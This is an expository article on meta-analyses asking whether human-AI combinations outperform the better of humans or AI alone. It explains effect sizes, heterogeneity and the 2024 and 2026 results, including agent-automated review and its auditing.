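# Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone? The meta-analytic evidence

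## What does it mean to fall short of the better partner?

On average, people working with an AI system do better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the system, does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by pooling 106 experiments, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI.

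Both works are meta-analyses, which combine the results of experiments published by other researchers. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI offered input and a person made the final decision. For example, a participant might look at a photograph of a bird, see an image classifier's label for it, and then choose a label. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, called the result the team's most surprising finding, because many people would have expected the combination to come out well ahead. How surprising it should be depends on exactly what fell short of what, and researchers do not always specify this carefully.

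### Three scores and four comparisons

For a given task, let H be the average performance of people alone, A that of the AI alone, and T that of the two together. The better partner is whichever has the higher average alone in that experiment, so its score is max(H, A). The preprint of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines four outcomes from these scores. An invented experiment shows how they differ. People alone classify 70% of cases correctly, the AI alone classifies 80% correctly, and people who see the AI's answers before deciding classify 76% correctly.

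| Outcome | Condition | H = 70, A = 80, T = 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | T > max(H, A) | No: 4 points short |
| Augmentation | T > H | Yes: 6 points above |
| Improvement on the AI | T > A | No: 4 points short |
| Worse than both | T < min(H, A) | No: 6 points above the weaker partner |

In this experiment, the AI helped people cut their errors from 30 in every hundred cases to 24. But the AI alone would have made only 20, so the combination shows a performance loss of 4 percentage points relative to the better partner.

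If the scores are swapped, so that people alone score 80, the AI alone 70, and the two together still 76, the performance loss is again 4 points. But now there is no augmentation, because the AI's advice has made people perform worse than they did alone. Synergy and augmentation can give different results only when the AI is the better partner, because when the human is better, max(H, A) is H and the two tests are the same.

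T can exceed both H and A only if the partners fail on different cases and there is some way to tell which of them to follow on each case. Merely averaging the partners' performance could not produce this synergy, because an average never exceeds the larger of the numbers that go into it. In the first version of the example, we can think of participants as starting from the AI's answers and sometimes overruling them. Each wrong answer they correct raises T by one from the AI's score of 80, and each right answer they spoil lowers it by one. A final score of 76 means that they spoiled four more answers than they corrected, for instance by correcting six and spoiling ten. If they had corrected ten and spoiled six, the score would have been 84 and the experiment would have shown synergy.

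### Which baseline is the right one

The choice of baseline depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a physician to make every diagnosis in a clinic, the clinic cannot use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether T exceeds H. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, and where the AI does not align with human values. If a company is free to use people, the AI or both, the relevant baseline is the better partner, because a combination that scores lower is a worse choice than that partner alone, at least on the performance measure in question. Cost, speed and rare but disastrous errors can change which option is best overall. An organisation that already runs an automated system and is thinking of adding a human reviewer should compare T with A.

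Much confusion comes from experiments that never test the AI alone. Such experiments can establish augmentation but not synergy, however large the improvement over unaided people, because nobody knows what the AI would have scored on its own.

The wording of the results can also mislead. In their discussion of the 2024 findings, Vaccaro and colleagues write that the combinations "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone". The 2026 update similarly says that combinations "underperformed either humans or AI working alone". Most readers will take "worse than either" to mean "worse than both", which is false of the average result in both papers, since both report that combinations beat people working alone. The introduction to the 2024 paper is accurate in saying that combinations did worse than at least one of the two. The preprint's supplement uses "negative synergy" only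 for combinations that perform worse than both partners, but a negative *estimate* of synergy, which both meta-analyses report, means only that the combination performed worse than the better partner.

The better partner may be the person in one experiment and the AI in another, so a combination that does worse than the better partner doesn't necessarily do worse than the AI. It can even beat both the average for people and the average for AI while falling short of the better partner every time. In one hypothetical experiment, people score 60, the AI 80 and the combination 75. In a second, people score 80, the AI 60 and the combination 75. People and the AI each average 70 across the two experiments, 5 points below the combination, but the combination scores 5 points below the better partner in both. Anyone who could tell in advance which partner was stronger would do better to use that partner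 alone.

### How a meta-analysis turns experiments into one number

Some experiments measure accuracy, others the time to finish a task or the quality of a piece of writing, and there is no sense in averaging percentage points with minutes. So the analysts first convert each result to an effect size, a difference without units. Both meta-analyses use Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / s

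Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their averages in the two conditions. J is a correction slightly below 1, which matters mainly in small samples, where the uncorrected ratio tends to be too large. In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, each score is one participant's average over all the cases that person judged, so s measures the spread between people. If that spread is 12 points in the invented experiment, the 6-point gain over the human alone gives a g of about 0.5, and the 4-point shortfall against the AI gives about −0.33. For measures on which lower is better, such as errors or minutes, the analysts reverse the sign so that a positive g always favours the combination.

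By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure practical importance. The same 6-point gain would be a g of 1.0 if participants' scores had a standard deviation of only 6 points, so you can't convert a g back into percentage points without knowing the standard deviation.

Meta-analysts then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A plain average would count an experiment on a dozen students as much as one on a thousand. In the simplest weighting scheme, each effect size gets a weight of 1/v, where v is its sampling variance, a measure of how much it would vary across repeats of the experiment with different participants. The weighted average is called the pooled estimate.

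Weighting by 1/v alone makes sense if every experiment is measuring one and the same true effect. That is hard to believe when one experiment has doctors reading scans and another has online workers looking for fake reviews. Both meta-analyses use a random-effects model instead, which assumes that true effects differ from experiment to experiment and estimates the average of them. The variance of the true effects, written τ², enters the weights, which in the basic model become 1/(v + τ²). Suppose a small experiment finds −0.6 with a sampling variance of 0.04, and a larger one finds +0.2 with a sampling variance of 0.01. Under the single-effect assumption the larger experiment gets four times the weight, and the pooled estimate is +0.04. If τ² is 0.1, the two weights become nearly equal and the estimate moves to −0.15. Even the sign has changed, although the data have not. (The model that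 both meta-analyses use has an extra level, because many experiments contribute several effect sizes that are not independent of one another.)

This variation in true effects is called heterogeneity. It is usually reported as I², the percentage of the variation among observed effect sizes that does not come from sampling error. In both meta-analyses I² is above 90% for synergy and for augmentation, so nearly all the variation between experiments' results reflects real differences in their tasks, participants, AI systems or methods. But because I² is a proportion, it does not measure how far apart the true effects are. If the variance of the true effects (τ²) is 0.1 and the typical sampling variance is 0.02, I² is about 83%. It is the same when τ² is 0.01 and the sampling variance is 0.002, although the true effects then have only a tenth of the variance.

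A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty about the pooled estimate. If researchers repeated the analysis many times on fresh samples, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true average. The 2024 estimate against the better partner is −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07, which excludes zero. Against the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues report +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. This interval includes zero, so the data leave open whether combinations beat the AI on average. Against the weaker partner the estimate is +1.14, which should rule out the reading that combinations do worse than both partners. All of these intervals concern an average. When heterogeneity is high, individual effects can scatter widely on both sides of zero even if the interval around the average is narrow.

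To find out why effects vary across experiments, analysts look for moderators, which are features of the task, the people, the AI or the study that are associated with larger or smaller effects. They estimate the average effect separately for, say, tasks that involve choosing an answer and tasks that involve writing something, then test whether the averages differ. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the experiments themselves. Even if participants in each experiment were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, the experiments were not randomly assigned to task types, and those with different tasks usually differ in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore treat the moderator results in their 2026 update as a source of hypotheses for further experiments.

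### Two older literatures

Psychologists who study human groups have long drawn a similar distinction. *Too close or too far hurts*, by Meslec and Curseu, defines weak synergy as a group performing better than its average member, and strong synergy as a group performing better than its best member. Synergy between a person and an AI corresponds to the strong kind. In the invented experiment, where the partners scored 70 and 80 alone, the combined score of 76 would count only as weak synergy, because it is one point above their average. According to *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, human groups often struggle to beat their best member and sometimes even their average one. But *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, by Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (Almaatouq is also an author of both human-AI meta-analyses), found a case where groups did better. It compared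 groups and individuals on tasks that varied in complexity, defined by the number of components and the dependencies between them. Teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on the complex tasks but not on the simple ones, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, a summary from the laboratory behind the study.

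The other precedent concerns prediction by experts and by formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the informal judgment of clinicians and similar experts with a statistical rule. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the rule did as well or better in every study, although Meehl had originally scored one for the clinicians because of a statistical error in it. In their own tally of 136 studies, the formula did better in 64, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the human judge did better in 8, even though the judges in most studies had more information than the formula did. The full report of that work, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the formulas were about 10% more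 accurate on average. In the notation above, these reviews compare H with A. They help show which partner is likely to be the better one, but they do not estimate T, the accuracy of a clinician who sees the formula's prediction and then decides.

Grove and Meehl reject the reply that practitioners "use both" methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. That is true, but a committee that sometimes follows the equation and sometimes overrules it is using a third method, and only testing can show how accurate that method is. Grove and Meehl do accept a skilled clinician's ratings as inputs to a formula. One of their examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items called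 for clinical judgment, some of it highly interpretive, and a fixed set of weights combined them. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%. People supplied much of the information and the formula made the prediction, whereas in nearly all the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis the person made the final decision.

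## How did the 2024 meta-analysis arrive at its estimate?

The estimate of −0.23 came from a project that began with a different purpose. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (Campero and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that Thomas Malone posted in June 2022, proposed a standard test of how much better people and computers perform together than apart. The test is the ratio T / max(H, A). A value above 1 means synergy, and 1.2 means the combination beats the better partner by 20%.

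### From a ratio to a meta-analysis

The preprint reviewed 79 published results and reported two new experiments with GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. In one experiment, 100 programmers wrote software with GPT-3's help and achieved a speed ratio of 1.27. In the other, 50 people who could not program used GPT-3 and did about as well as the programmers, although neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone.

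The published results were much less encouraging. The supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, in the version submitted to *Nature Human Behaviour*, lists them individually. The highest ratio, 1.36, came from an experiment in which people answered 57% of questions correctly, the AI 50% and the two together 78%. The lowest, 0.44, came from an experiment on editing food ingredients, in which people scored 17%, the AI 75% and the two together 33%. Only 38% of the ratios were above 1, and their mean was 0.96. The authors also asked researchers who had written papers of this kind to guess these figures, and 49 replied. Their median guesses were both too high, at 50% of experiments showing a gain and an average ratio of 1.2.

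The review of past results became the whole paper during peer review, according to the correspondence with the authors that Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*. In May 2023 the editors turned down the first version but invited a revision. They wanted the review to reach beyond 2021, the only year it had searched, and they wanted the GPT-3 experiments repeated on another task. One of the three reviewers, a computer scientist, instead recommended cutting the GPT-3 work, playing down the ratio, and looking for study features associated with synergy. Another reviewer objected that average performance misses rare but serious errors. The authors followed the computer scientist's advice, dropping both experiments and replacing the ratio with Hedges' g. They also expanded the review from 25 papers to 74.

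In the second round of review, the authors were using "strong synergy" for combinations that beat both partners and "weak synergy" for those that beat only one, usually the person. The same reviewer pointed out that a strong AI improving a weaker person's performance is doing what Google and Photoshop also do, and that synergy should benefit both sides, so the authors changed the terms to "human-AI synergy" and "human augmentation".

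Replacing the ratio with Hedges' g meant that the size of an effect no longer depended on whether one counted successes or failures. Measured as a ratio, going from 90% to 95% correct is a gain of about 6%, but it also halves the errors. Hedges' g has the same size either way, because counting errors instead changes neither the distance between the averages nor the spread of the scores. But g requires a standard deviation for each condition, and the authors had noted in the first version that most of their studies did not include enough data to calculate statistical weights. Under the new method, they had to exclude any experiment for which they could not recover the standard deviations.

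### Which experiments qualified

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their criteria, meaning that they put them on public record to limit their freedom to adjust them later. They were not coming to the question fresh, since they had already seen the first version's results by the time they ran the new search in July 2023. Still, the criteria are fairly mechanical. A paper had to:

- present an original experiment in which a person and an AI system worked together on a task;
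- report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, in numbers;
- give the experimental design, the number of participants in each condition and the standard deviations, or enough information to calculate them;
- be in English.

The second criterion has the most effect on what the estimate means. A study of synergy needs it, but it excludes much of the research that people cite on this question. Vaccaro and colleagues mention Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment in *Science* on generative AI and productivity as typical of work that compares people with and without AI but never measures how the AI performs alone. The criterion also excludes tasks that one or both partners cannot do alone, such as the one in the team's own GPT-3 experiment with non-programmers, which they say showed a very strong form of synergy.

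The team searched the Association for Computing Machinery's Digital Library, the Association for Information Systems' eLibrary and the Web of Science, which covers journals across the sciences. An abstract had to contain at least one word from each of four groups: people, AI, collaboration (such as "assist", "aid" or "help") and experiments. For the first version, the team had also searched the engineering database IEEE Xplore and the preprint server arXiv. The final version left out both and included only peer-reviewed publications dated from 1 January 2020 to 30 June 2023. To catch papers that the search terms missed, the team also checked what each qualifying paper cited and which later papers cited it.

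The search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the inclusion criteria. These contained 106 experiments, which the team defined as separate sets of participants. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, because many of them tested several versions of an AI system or measured performance in several ways.

When a paper reported a standard error, the team could calculate the standard deviation by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of participants. For example, a standard error of 1.2 points with 100 participants means a standard deviation of 12 points. For some papers, they recalculated everything from the raw data. If a paper showed its results only in a graph, they wrote to the authors, and if nobody answered, they measured the graph with WebPlotDigitizer, a program that converts points in an image into numbers. They left out an experiment if the paper didn't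 contain the values they needed in any form and the authors didn't reply.

### One effect size, worked by hand

Suppose that 40 people classify images alone and average 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Another 40 see an AI's answers first and average 76%, with a standard deviation of 11. The pooled standard deviation is

s = √[(39 × 13² + 39 × 11²) / 78] = √145 ≈ 12.0

The 6-point difference divided by 12.0 is 0.50. The small-sample correction J is approximately 1 − 3/(4 × 78 − 1), or 0.99, which reduces the effect size for augmentation to g = 0.49.

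The analysts also need to know how precise this figure is. For two separate groups, the usual approximation to the sampling variance is

v = 1/40 + 1/40 + g²/(2 × 80) ≈ 0.052

The standard error is the square root of v, about 0.23, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.94. An experiment on 80 people with a healthy-looking gain of 6 points is therefore compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one, which is the ordinary reason for pooling experiments. (The formula is different when the same people work both with and without the AI, as they did for 198 of the 370 effect sizes. Someone who scores well alone tends to score well with the AI too, and this usually makes the difference between the two scores more precise.)

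### A standard deviation for the AI

Synergy is harder to calculate because the better partner may be the AI, and an AI system is not a group of participants with a spread of abilities. In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same formulas to the human alone, the AI alone and the combination. If N participants each judge M cases, participant i's score xᵢ is their average over those M cases. The condition's mean and standard deviation are those of the N scores.

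This is straightforward for people. For the AI, xᵢ is most naturally read as the AI's score on the cases that participant i saw. If each participant gets a different random selection of 20 images, the AI might be right on 17 of one person's images and 15 of another's, and its standard deviation measures the variation due to that random selection. The AI's sample size is N, the number of participants, even though there is only one AI.

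If everyone judges the same images, however, the AI has the same score N times over and the formula gives a standard deviation of zero. This has a noticeable effect on g. Say the AI scores 80% on a fixed set of images, and the 40 people who see its answers again average 76% with a standard deviation of 11. Pooling 11 with zero gives

s = √[(39 × 11² + 39 × 0²) / 78] ≈ 7.8

and the 4-point shortfall becomes g = −0.51. If we divided by the standard deviation of the people who had the AI's help, and left the AI out of it, g would be −0.36. The shortfall looks about 40% larger only because a zero went into the pool.

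This can't turn a gain into a loss in any single experiment, and it doesn't affect augmentation, which doesn't use the AI's own score. But the synergy estimate averages comparisons with the AI, which was the better partner for 249 of the 370 effect sizes, and comparisons with people, who were better for the other 121. Wherever the AI's standard deviation is close to zero, a difference of one percentage point counts for more in a comparison with the AI than in a comparison with people. How much this changes the average depends on how many experimenters showed everyone the same cases.

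A related weakness, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, is that their weights reflect the variation between participants but not the number of cases. Some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on as few as 15. An AI that is right 80% of the time in the long run will often score around 70% or 90% on 15 images, because the standard error is about 10 percentage points. With 500 images, the standard error is below 2 points.

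### Why 370 effect sizes are not 370 independent results

In the team's first version, the six highest of the 79 ratios all came from one paper on answering questions, and the six lowest came from two papers. Counting these twelve ratios as separate pieces of evidence would overstate how much is known.

The dependence has two sources. Results from one experiment usually share a task, an AI system and a pool of participants, so their true effects tend to be similar. The results may also share sampling error. Suppose an experimenter compares three versions of an AI assistant with a single group of 40 people working alone. If that group happens to contain unusually weak performers, all three versions will look better than they should. With 40 people in every group, each comparison has a sampling variance of about 0.05, and half of it comes from the shared group. The average of three independent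 comparisons would have a variance of about 0.017, but the average of these three has a variance of about 0.033, twice as large. An analyst who overlooked the shared group would therefore report too narrow a confidence interval.

Vaccaro and colleagues deal with the similarity of true effects by using a three-level model. They describe it in words, but in symbols the standard form is

gᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

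where gᵢⱼ is the i-th effect size from experiment j. The other terms are:

- μ, the average true effect over all experiments, which is what the pooled estimate estimates;
- uⱼ, the amount by which experiment j as a whole departs from that average, perhaps because its task suits collaboration unusually well;
- wᵢⱼ, the further departure of one effect size from the others in its experiment, for instance because one version of the AI's advice was clearer;
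- eᵢⱼ, sampling error, which would shrink towards zero with enough participants.

The model estimates the variances of u and w from the data and takes the variance of e from calculations like the one for v above. For synergy, 73.8% of the variation lies between experiments and 23.9% between effect sizes from the same experiment. These add up to the I² of 97.7%, and the remaining 2.3% is sampling error.

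We can use these shares to estimate how the model weights an experiment. If we set the total variance of a typical effect size at 100, an experiment that contributes one effect size has a variance of 100. If another contributes ten, averaging them shrinks the parts of the variance that differ among them but not the part they share, so their average has a variance of 73.8 + 26.2/10, or about 76. Weights are proportional to the inverse of the variance, so the experiment with ten effect sizes gets about 1.3 times the weight of the experiment with one. A plain average of all 370 effect sizes would have given it ten times the weight. Experiments with many participants also get little more weight than those with few, because sampling error is a small part of the total variance.

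To account for shared control groups, the team used robust variance estimation, which calculates the uncertainty of the average from how widely whole experiments scatter around it. This method does not assume that sampling errors within an experiment are independent. The team based its confidence intervals on the t distribution, which makes them slightly wider than the normal distribution would, to allow for the limited number of experiments.

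### The pooled results

The estimate of −0.23 relative to the better of the two alone has a standard error of about 0.08, which puts it nearly three standard errors below zero. The estimate relative to people alone was g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. By the usual conventions, the average loss relative to the better of the two is small, and the average gain over people alone is medium to large.

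The comparison with the AI alone appears only in the supplement. The estimate is +0.30 in favour of the combinations, but its confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.072). The interval is wide because results vary even more on this comparison than on the others (I² = 99.3%). In some experiments the AI was much weaker than the human, and the combination easily outperformed it. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), is slightly wrong to say that human-AI teams on average "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own".

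For synergy, the estimated variance of the true effects (τ²) is 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. For augmentation, where I² is 93.8%, the standard deviation is about 0.63, roughly equal to the average. Gains over people working alone are therefore fairly general in these experiments, but the combination sometimes beat the better partner and sometimes did worse. Of the 315 effect sizes that measured accuracy on decision tasks, 140 showed synergy and 175 showed the combination doing worse than the better partner.

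With so much variation, it is reasonable to ask whether the average means anything. The team raised this doubt in the supplement to its first version of the work, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, where it declined to calculate a weighted average. The team argued that its studies covered so many combinations of tasks, people and technologies that a single figure would be like "the average weight of all the animals on earth", from micro-organisms to large mammals. Anyone calculating that figure, it added, would also have to choose between weighting each measurement by its precision and weighting each kind of animal by its numbers.

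A random-effects model answers part of this objection, because it allows for different true effects. But it doesn't settle how much each task should count. The −0.23 is an average that weights experiments roughly equally, so it reflects the mix of tasks that researchers chose to study between 2020 and 2023. If they had run twice as many experiments on some task where combinations do well, the average would have been higher, even though people and AI worked together no differently. An average weighted by how often each task comes up in real work could be quite different, but nobody has the data to calculate it.

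### How stable is the estimate?

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether the result depended on particular choices or particular data.

| Analysis | Synergy, g | Augmentation, g |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Effect sizes grouped by paper | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.04) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Outliers and influential results removed | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.69) |
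| Estimated data omitted | −0.21 (−0.36 to −0.05) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.75) |
| One result, experiment or paper left out at a time | −0.28 to −0.19 | 0.61 to 0.66 |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The last row gives the range of pooled estimates.

Grouping by paper allows for the possibility that experiments in the same paper resemble each other, even with different participants, because the same researchers designed them. It widens the intervals a little and barely changes the estimates. The team treated an effect size as an outlier if it lay more than three standard deviations from the mean or had an unusually strong influence on the average. They found 11 outliers for synergy and 9 for augmentation. Removing the 11 makes the synergy estimate slightly more negative, so a few very poor results can't explain the shortfall. The fourth row excludes values that the team read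 off graphs or estimated from other information in the papers.

In leave-one-out analyses, the researchers recalculated the average after removing one effect size at a time, then one experiment at a time, then one paper at a time. The synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 and was statistically significant every time. The researchers also tested for publication bias and found signs of it for augmentation but not for synergy.

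These checks are good evidence that no single paper, doubtful measurement or extreme result produced the estimate, but they cannot detect a problem that affects most of the data. They all use the same eligibility criteria and the same way of calculating g, so they don't show whether the estimate would change with a different standard deviation for the AI, or with experiments that the criteria excluded. The team made its data and code public so that others could try alternatives. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) built on that release by re-coding the same studies for features likely to help or hinder people's learning.

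### What was in the sample

Most of the effect sizes come from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Vaccaro and colleagues say in the paper that these decision tasks account for about 85% of effect sizes, but a table in their supplement lists 336 of 370, or 91%. The difference seems to come from 24 effect sizes for tasks in which participants gave a numerical estimate, which they class as decisions in the supplement. Without those, the count is 312, or 84%. Only 34 effect sizes, about 9%, came from tasks with open-ended responses, such as writing a summary.

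Images were the most common material, with 164 effect sizes, followed by text with 96. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Sixty-five effect sizes came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which the researchers produced the AI's output themselves. This lets researchers control how often and where the AI is wrong, which helps them isolate a cause. But the errors they invent may differ from a real system's, and whether people can catch an AI's errors depends heavily on what the errors look like.

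The person nearly always made the final decision. Only 4 effect sizes, from 3 experiments, involved dividing the task between the person and the AI in advance. The window for inclusion ended in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so experiments with it had little time to pass peer review and enter the sample.

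## Does the result hold for generative AI and in other reviews?

The 2024 sample contains very little generative AI. Compared with the better of the two alone, people and AI together did better in more recently published experiments than in older ones, which hints that the shortfall was already shrinking.

### The change from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered publication year as a possible moderator. Synergy varied by year, and the variation was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Their supplement gives a separate estimate for each year.

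| Year published | Effect sizes | g against the better partner | g against people alone | g against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 2022 | 130 | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2023 (to June) | 65 | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The average shortfall comes entirely from papers published in 2020 and 2021. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the meta-analysis as finding no overall effect in either direction for 2022 and 2023. That is fair, since both years' intervals include zero, but it doesn't establish that combinations in those years did as well as the better of the two alone. Averaging the two yearly estimates, weighted by their precision, gives about +0.07, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.32. This is consistent with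 a loss somewhat smaller than the overall shortfall of 0.23, or a gain somewhat larger than it. The same rough calculation for 2020 and 2021 gives −0.51, with an interval from −0.73 to −0.29.

In 2022, people and AI together outperformed people alone by an average of 0.58 and AI alone by an average of 0.82, but they only matched the better of the two, which was sometimes the person and sometimes the AI.

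People working with AI kept an advantage of close to 0.6 standard deviations over people alone for three years, but after 2021 they moved from slightly behind the AI alone to well ahead of it, a change of a whole standard deviation. If AI advice was adding about as much to people's scores as before, the AI systems in the later experiments were probably weaker relative to the participants, although this is only a rough inference because the two comparisons use different standard deviations. The improvement would then have come largely from researchers' choice of tasks and systems, and not necessarily from people getting better at working with AI.

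Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that researchers had begun to design their studies with synergy in mind. They call the trend suggestive, and add that any progress was slow compared with that of AI itself. We can't tell from four yearly averages which explanation is right. Publication year is also a poor guide to the age of the AI, since a paper may appear long after the experiment.

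Still, the trend makes a prediction of sorts. If it had continued, experiments published since 2023 should show combinations beating the better partner.

### How AutoAnalysis collects its evidence

*AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Vaccaro and colleagues built it because reviews in this field go out of date quickly and are laborious to repeat. They preregistered the search, the criteria for including studies and the main analyses, then had AI agents do nearly all of the work. These agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web search. They repeat the process on a schedule and add new studies that qualify.

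The team began by collecting 1,759 records of papers in June 2026. Some came from searching abstracts in the ACM Digital Library and the Web of Science for terms such as "large language model", "GPT", "Claude" and "Midjourney". Others came from the study lists of twelve recent reviews on related subjects. Four of these reviews concern education, and the rest cover creativity, software development, medicine and productivity at work.

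The collection then grew through citations. Whenever a paper qualifies, an agent retrieves everything it cites and everything that cites it, and those that qualify become starting points for the next round. By 26 October 2026 this had produced 15,495 records. A screening agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read each title and abstract and kept 2,403. A second agent, running on the more powerful GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full text of each of these, judged it against all the criteria and accepted 420 papers. It then extracted the means, standard deviations and numbers of participants, along with features such as the type of task, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes.

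Searching by citation avoids having to guess the words that authors use in their abstracts, but it misses any paper that neither cites nor is cited by a paper in the network. For papers outside the ACM's library, the agent looked for a readable copy among open-access sources, so an experiment behind a paywall was less likely to be read in full.

After extraction, the statistical analysis is nearly the same as in 2024, so the two sets of results are easy to compare. Any weakness in the method also carries over, including the doubt about what standard deviation an AI system should have.

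### What the new entry criteria let in

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Any, including output written by researchers | Generative AI only |
| Scores a paper must report | People alone, AI alone, combination | People alone, combination |
| Publication | Peer-reviewed, January 2020 to June 2023 | Peer-reviewed, collected up to 26 October 2026 |
| Evidence on augmentation | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes, 451 experiments |
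| Evidence on synergy | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes, 54 experiments |

The most important change is in the second row. Because AutoAnalysis doesn't require an AI-only score, it can include the many experiments that only compare people with and without AI. This gives it over five times as many effect sizes for augmentation as before. It has fewer than half as many for synergy, even though the field is now much larger. Only 12% of the experiments tested the AI by itself, which is necessary for measuring synergy.

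As a result, the two headline averages no longer describe the same experiments. The gain over people comes from 451 experiments, and the shortfall comes from the 54 that have an AI-only score. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these 54 may differ systematically from the others. Testing the AI alone is simple when a task consists of questions with known answers, but much harder when the task is a week of software development or a long piece of writing that depends on a person's instructions. The 54 experiments may therefore lean towards tasks that an AI can finish without help, and the AI is likely to be hard to beat on those tasks.

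AutoAnalysis also excludes "Wizard of Oz" experiments, rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so its results come from real systems and the errors they produce.

### The pooled results

Combinations of people and generative AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61) but did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35, CI −0.52 to −0.18). Both effects are in the same direction as in 2024, and Vaccaro and colleagues say the two sets of studies barely overlap.

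The increase in the estimated shortfall from 0.23 to 0.35 could easily be chance, because the difference of 0.12 is about the size of its standard error. The decline in estimated augmentation from 0.64 to 0.53 is a little over one and a half standard errors, which is also weak evidence of a change.

The comparison with 2022 and 2023, the later years of the 2024 data, is more informative. The rough average for those years was +0.07, about 0.42 above the new estimate, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors. So the upward trend did not continue into the experiments with generative AI. We would expect this if the earlier rise came from pairing people with relatively weak AI, but the two collections differ in too many ways to prove it.

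The size of the new shortfall depends heavily on a few experiments. The team counted an experiment as an outlier if its results differed significantly (p < 0.05) from what a model fitted to the other experiments predicted. If the model described the data well, about one experiment in twenty, or roughly 3 of the 54, should be outliers by this rule, but 8 were. Without those 8, the estimate shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero (p = 0.004).

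If all 54 experiments had equal weight, those eight would need to average about −1.2 to pull the estimate from −0.20 down to −0.35. These are very large losses, and 15% of the experiments account for over 40% of the average shortfall. In 2024 the outliers had the opposite effect.

The better summary is −0.35 if people in those eight experiments really did make a very capable AI's results much worse, and −0.20 if the agent misread a number. Outliers are a minor problem for augmentation, where removing 49 of the 451 experiments only lowers the estimate from 0.53 to 0.45.

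Heterogeneity is again very high, with an I² of 93.8% for synergy and 92.9% for augmentation.

### How well did anyone check the agents?

The agents in an automated review might miss papers, include papers that don't qualify or copy the wrong numbers, and the confidence interval wouldn't reflect these errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked for them in two ways.

While developing the pipeline, they repeatedly compared the agents' work with their own. For extraction, they calculated effect sizes themselves and compared the records field by field. Once the pipeline was final, they reviewed 30 more papers each for screening, full-text review and extraction. They don't report how often they agreed with the agents and describe the exercise as a sanity check.

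They also set up an auditing agent on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, to reduce the chance that it would make the same errors as the GPT models. The agent drew a random sample of 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. According to the team, the screening disagreements were over borderline cases, and the full-text disagreements arose because the agent couldn't access the paper.

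The paper calls this high reliability, but the percentages are less impressive than they look because most decisions were rejections. The pipeline rejected about 84% of records at screening and 83% of papers at full-text review, so an auditor that rejected everything without reading it would agree with the pipeline about that often in a typical sample. The actual auditor does seem to have agreed with every full-text decision where it could read the paper.

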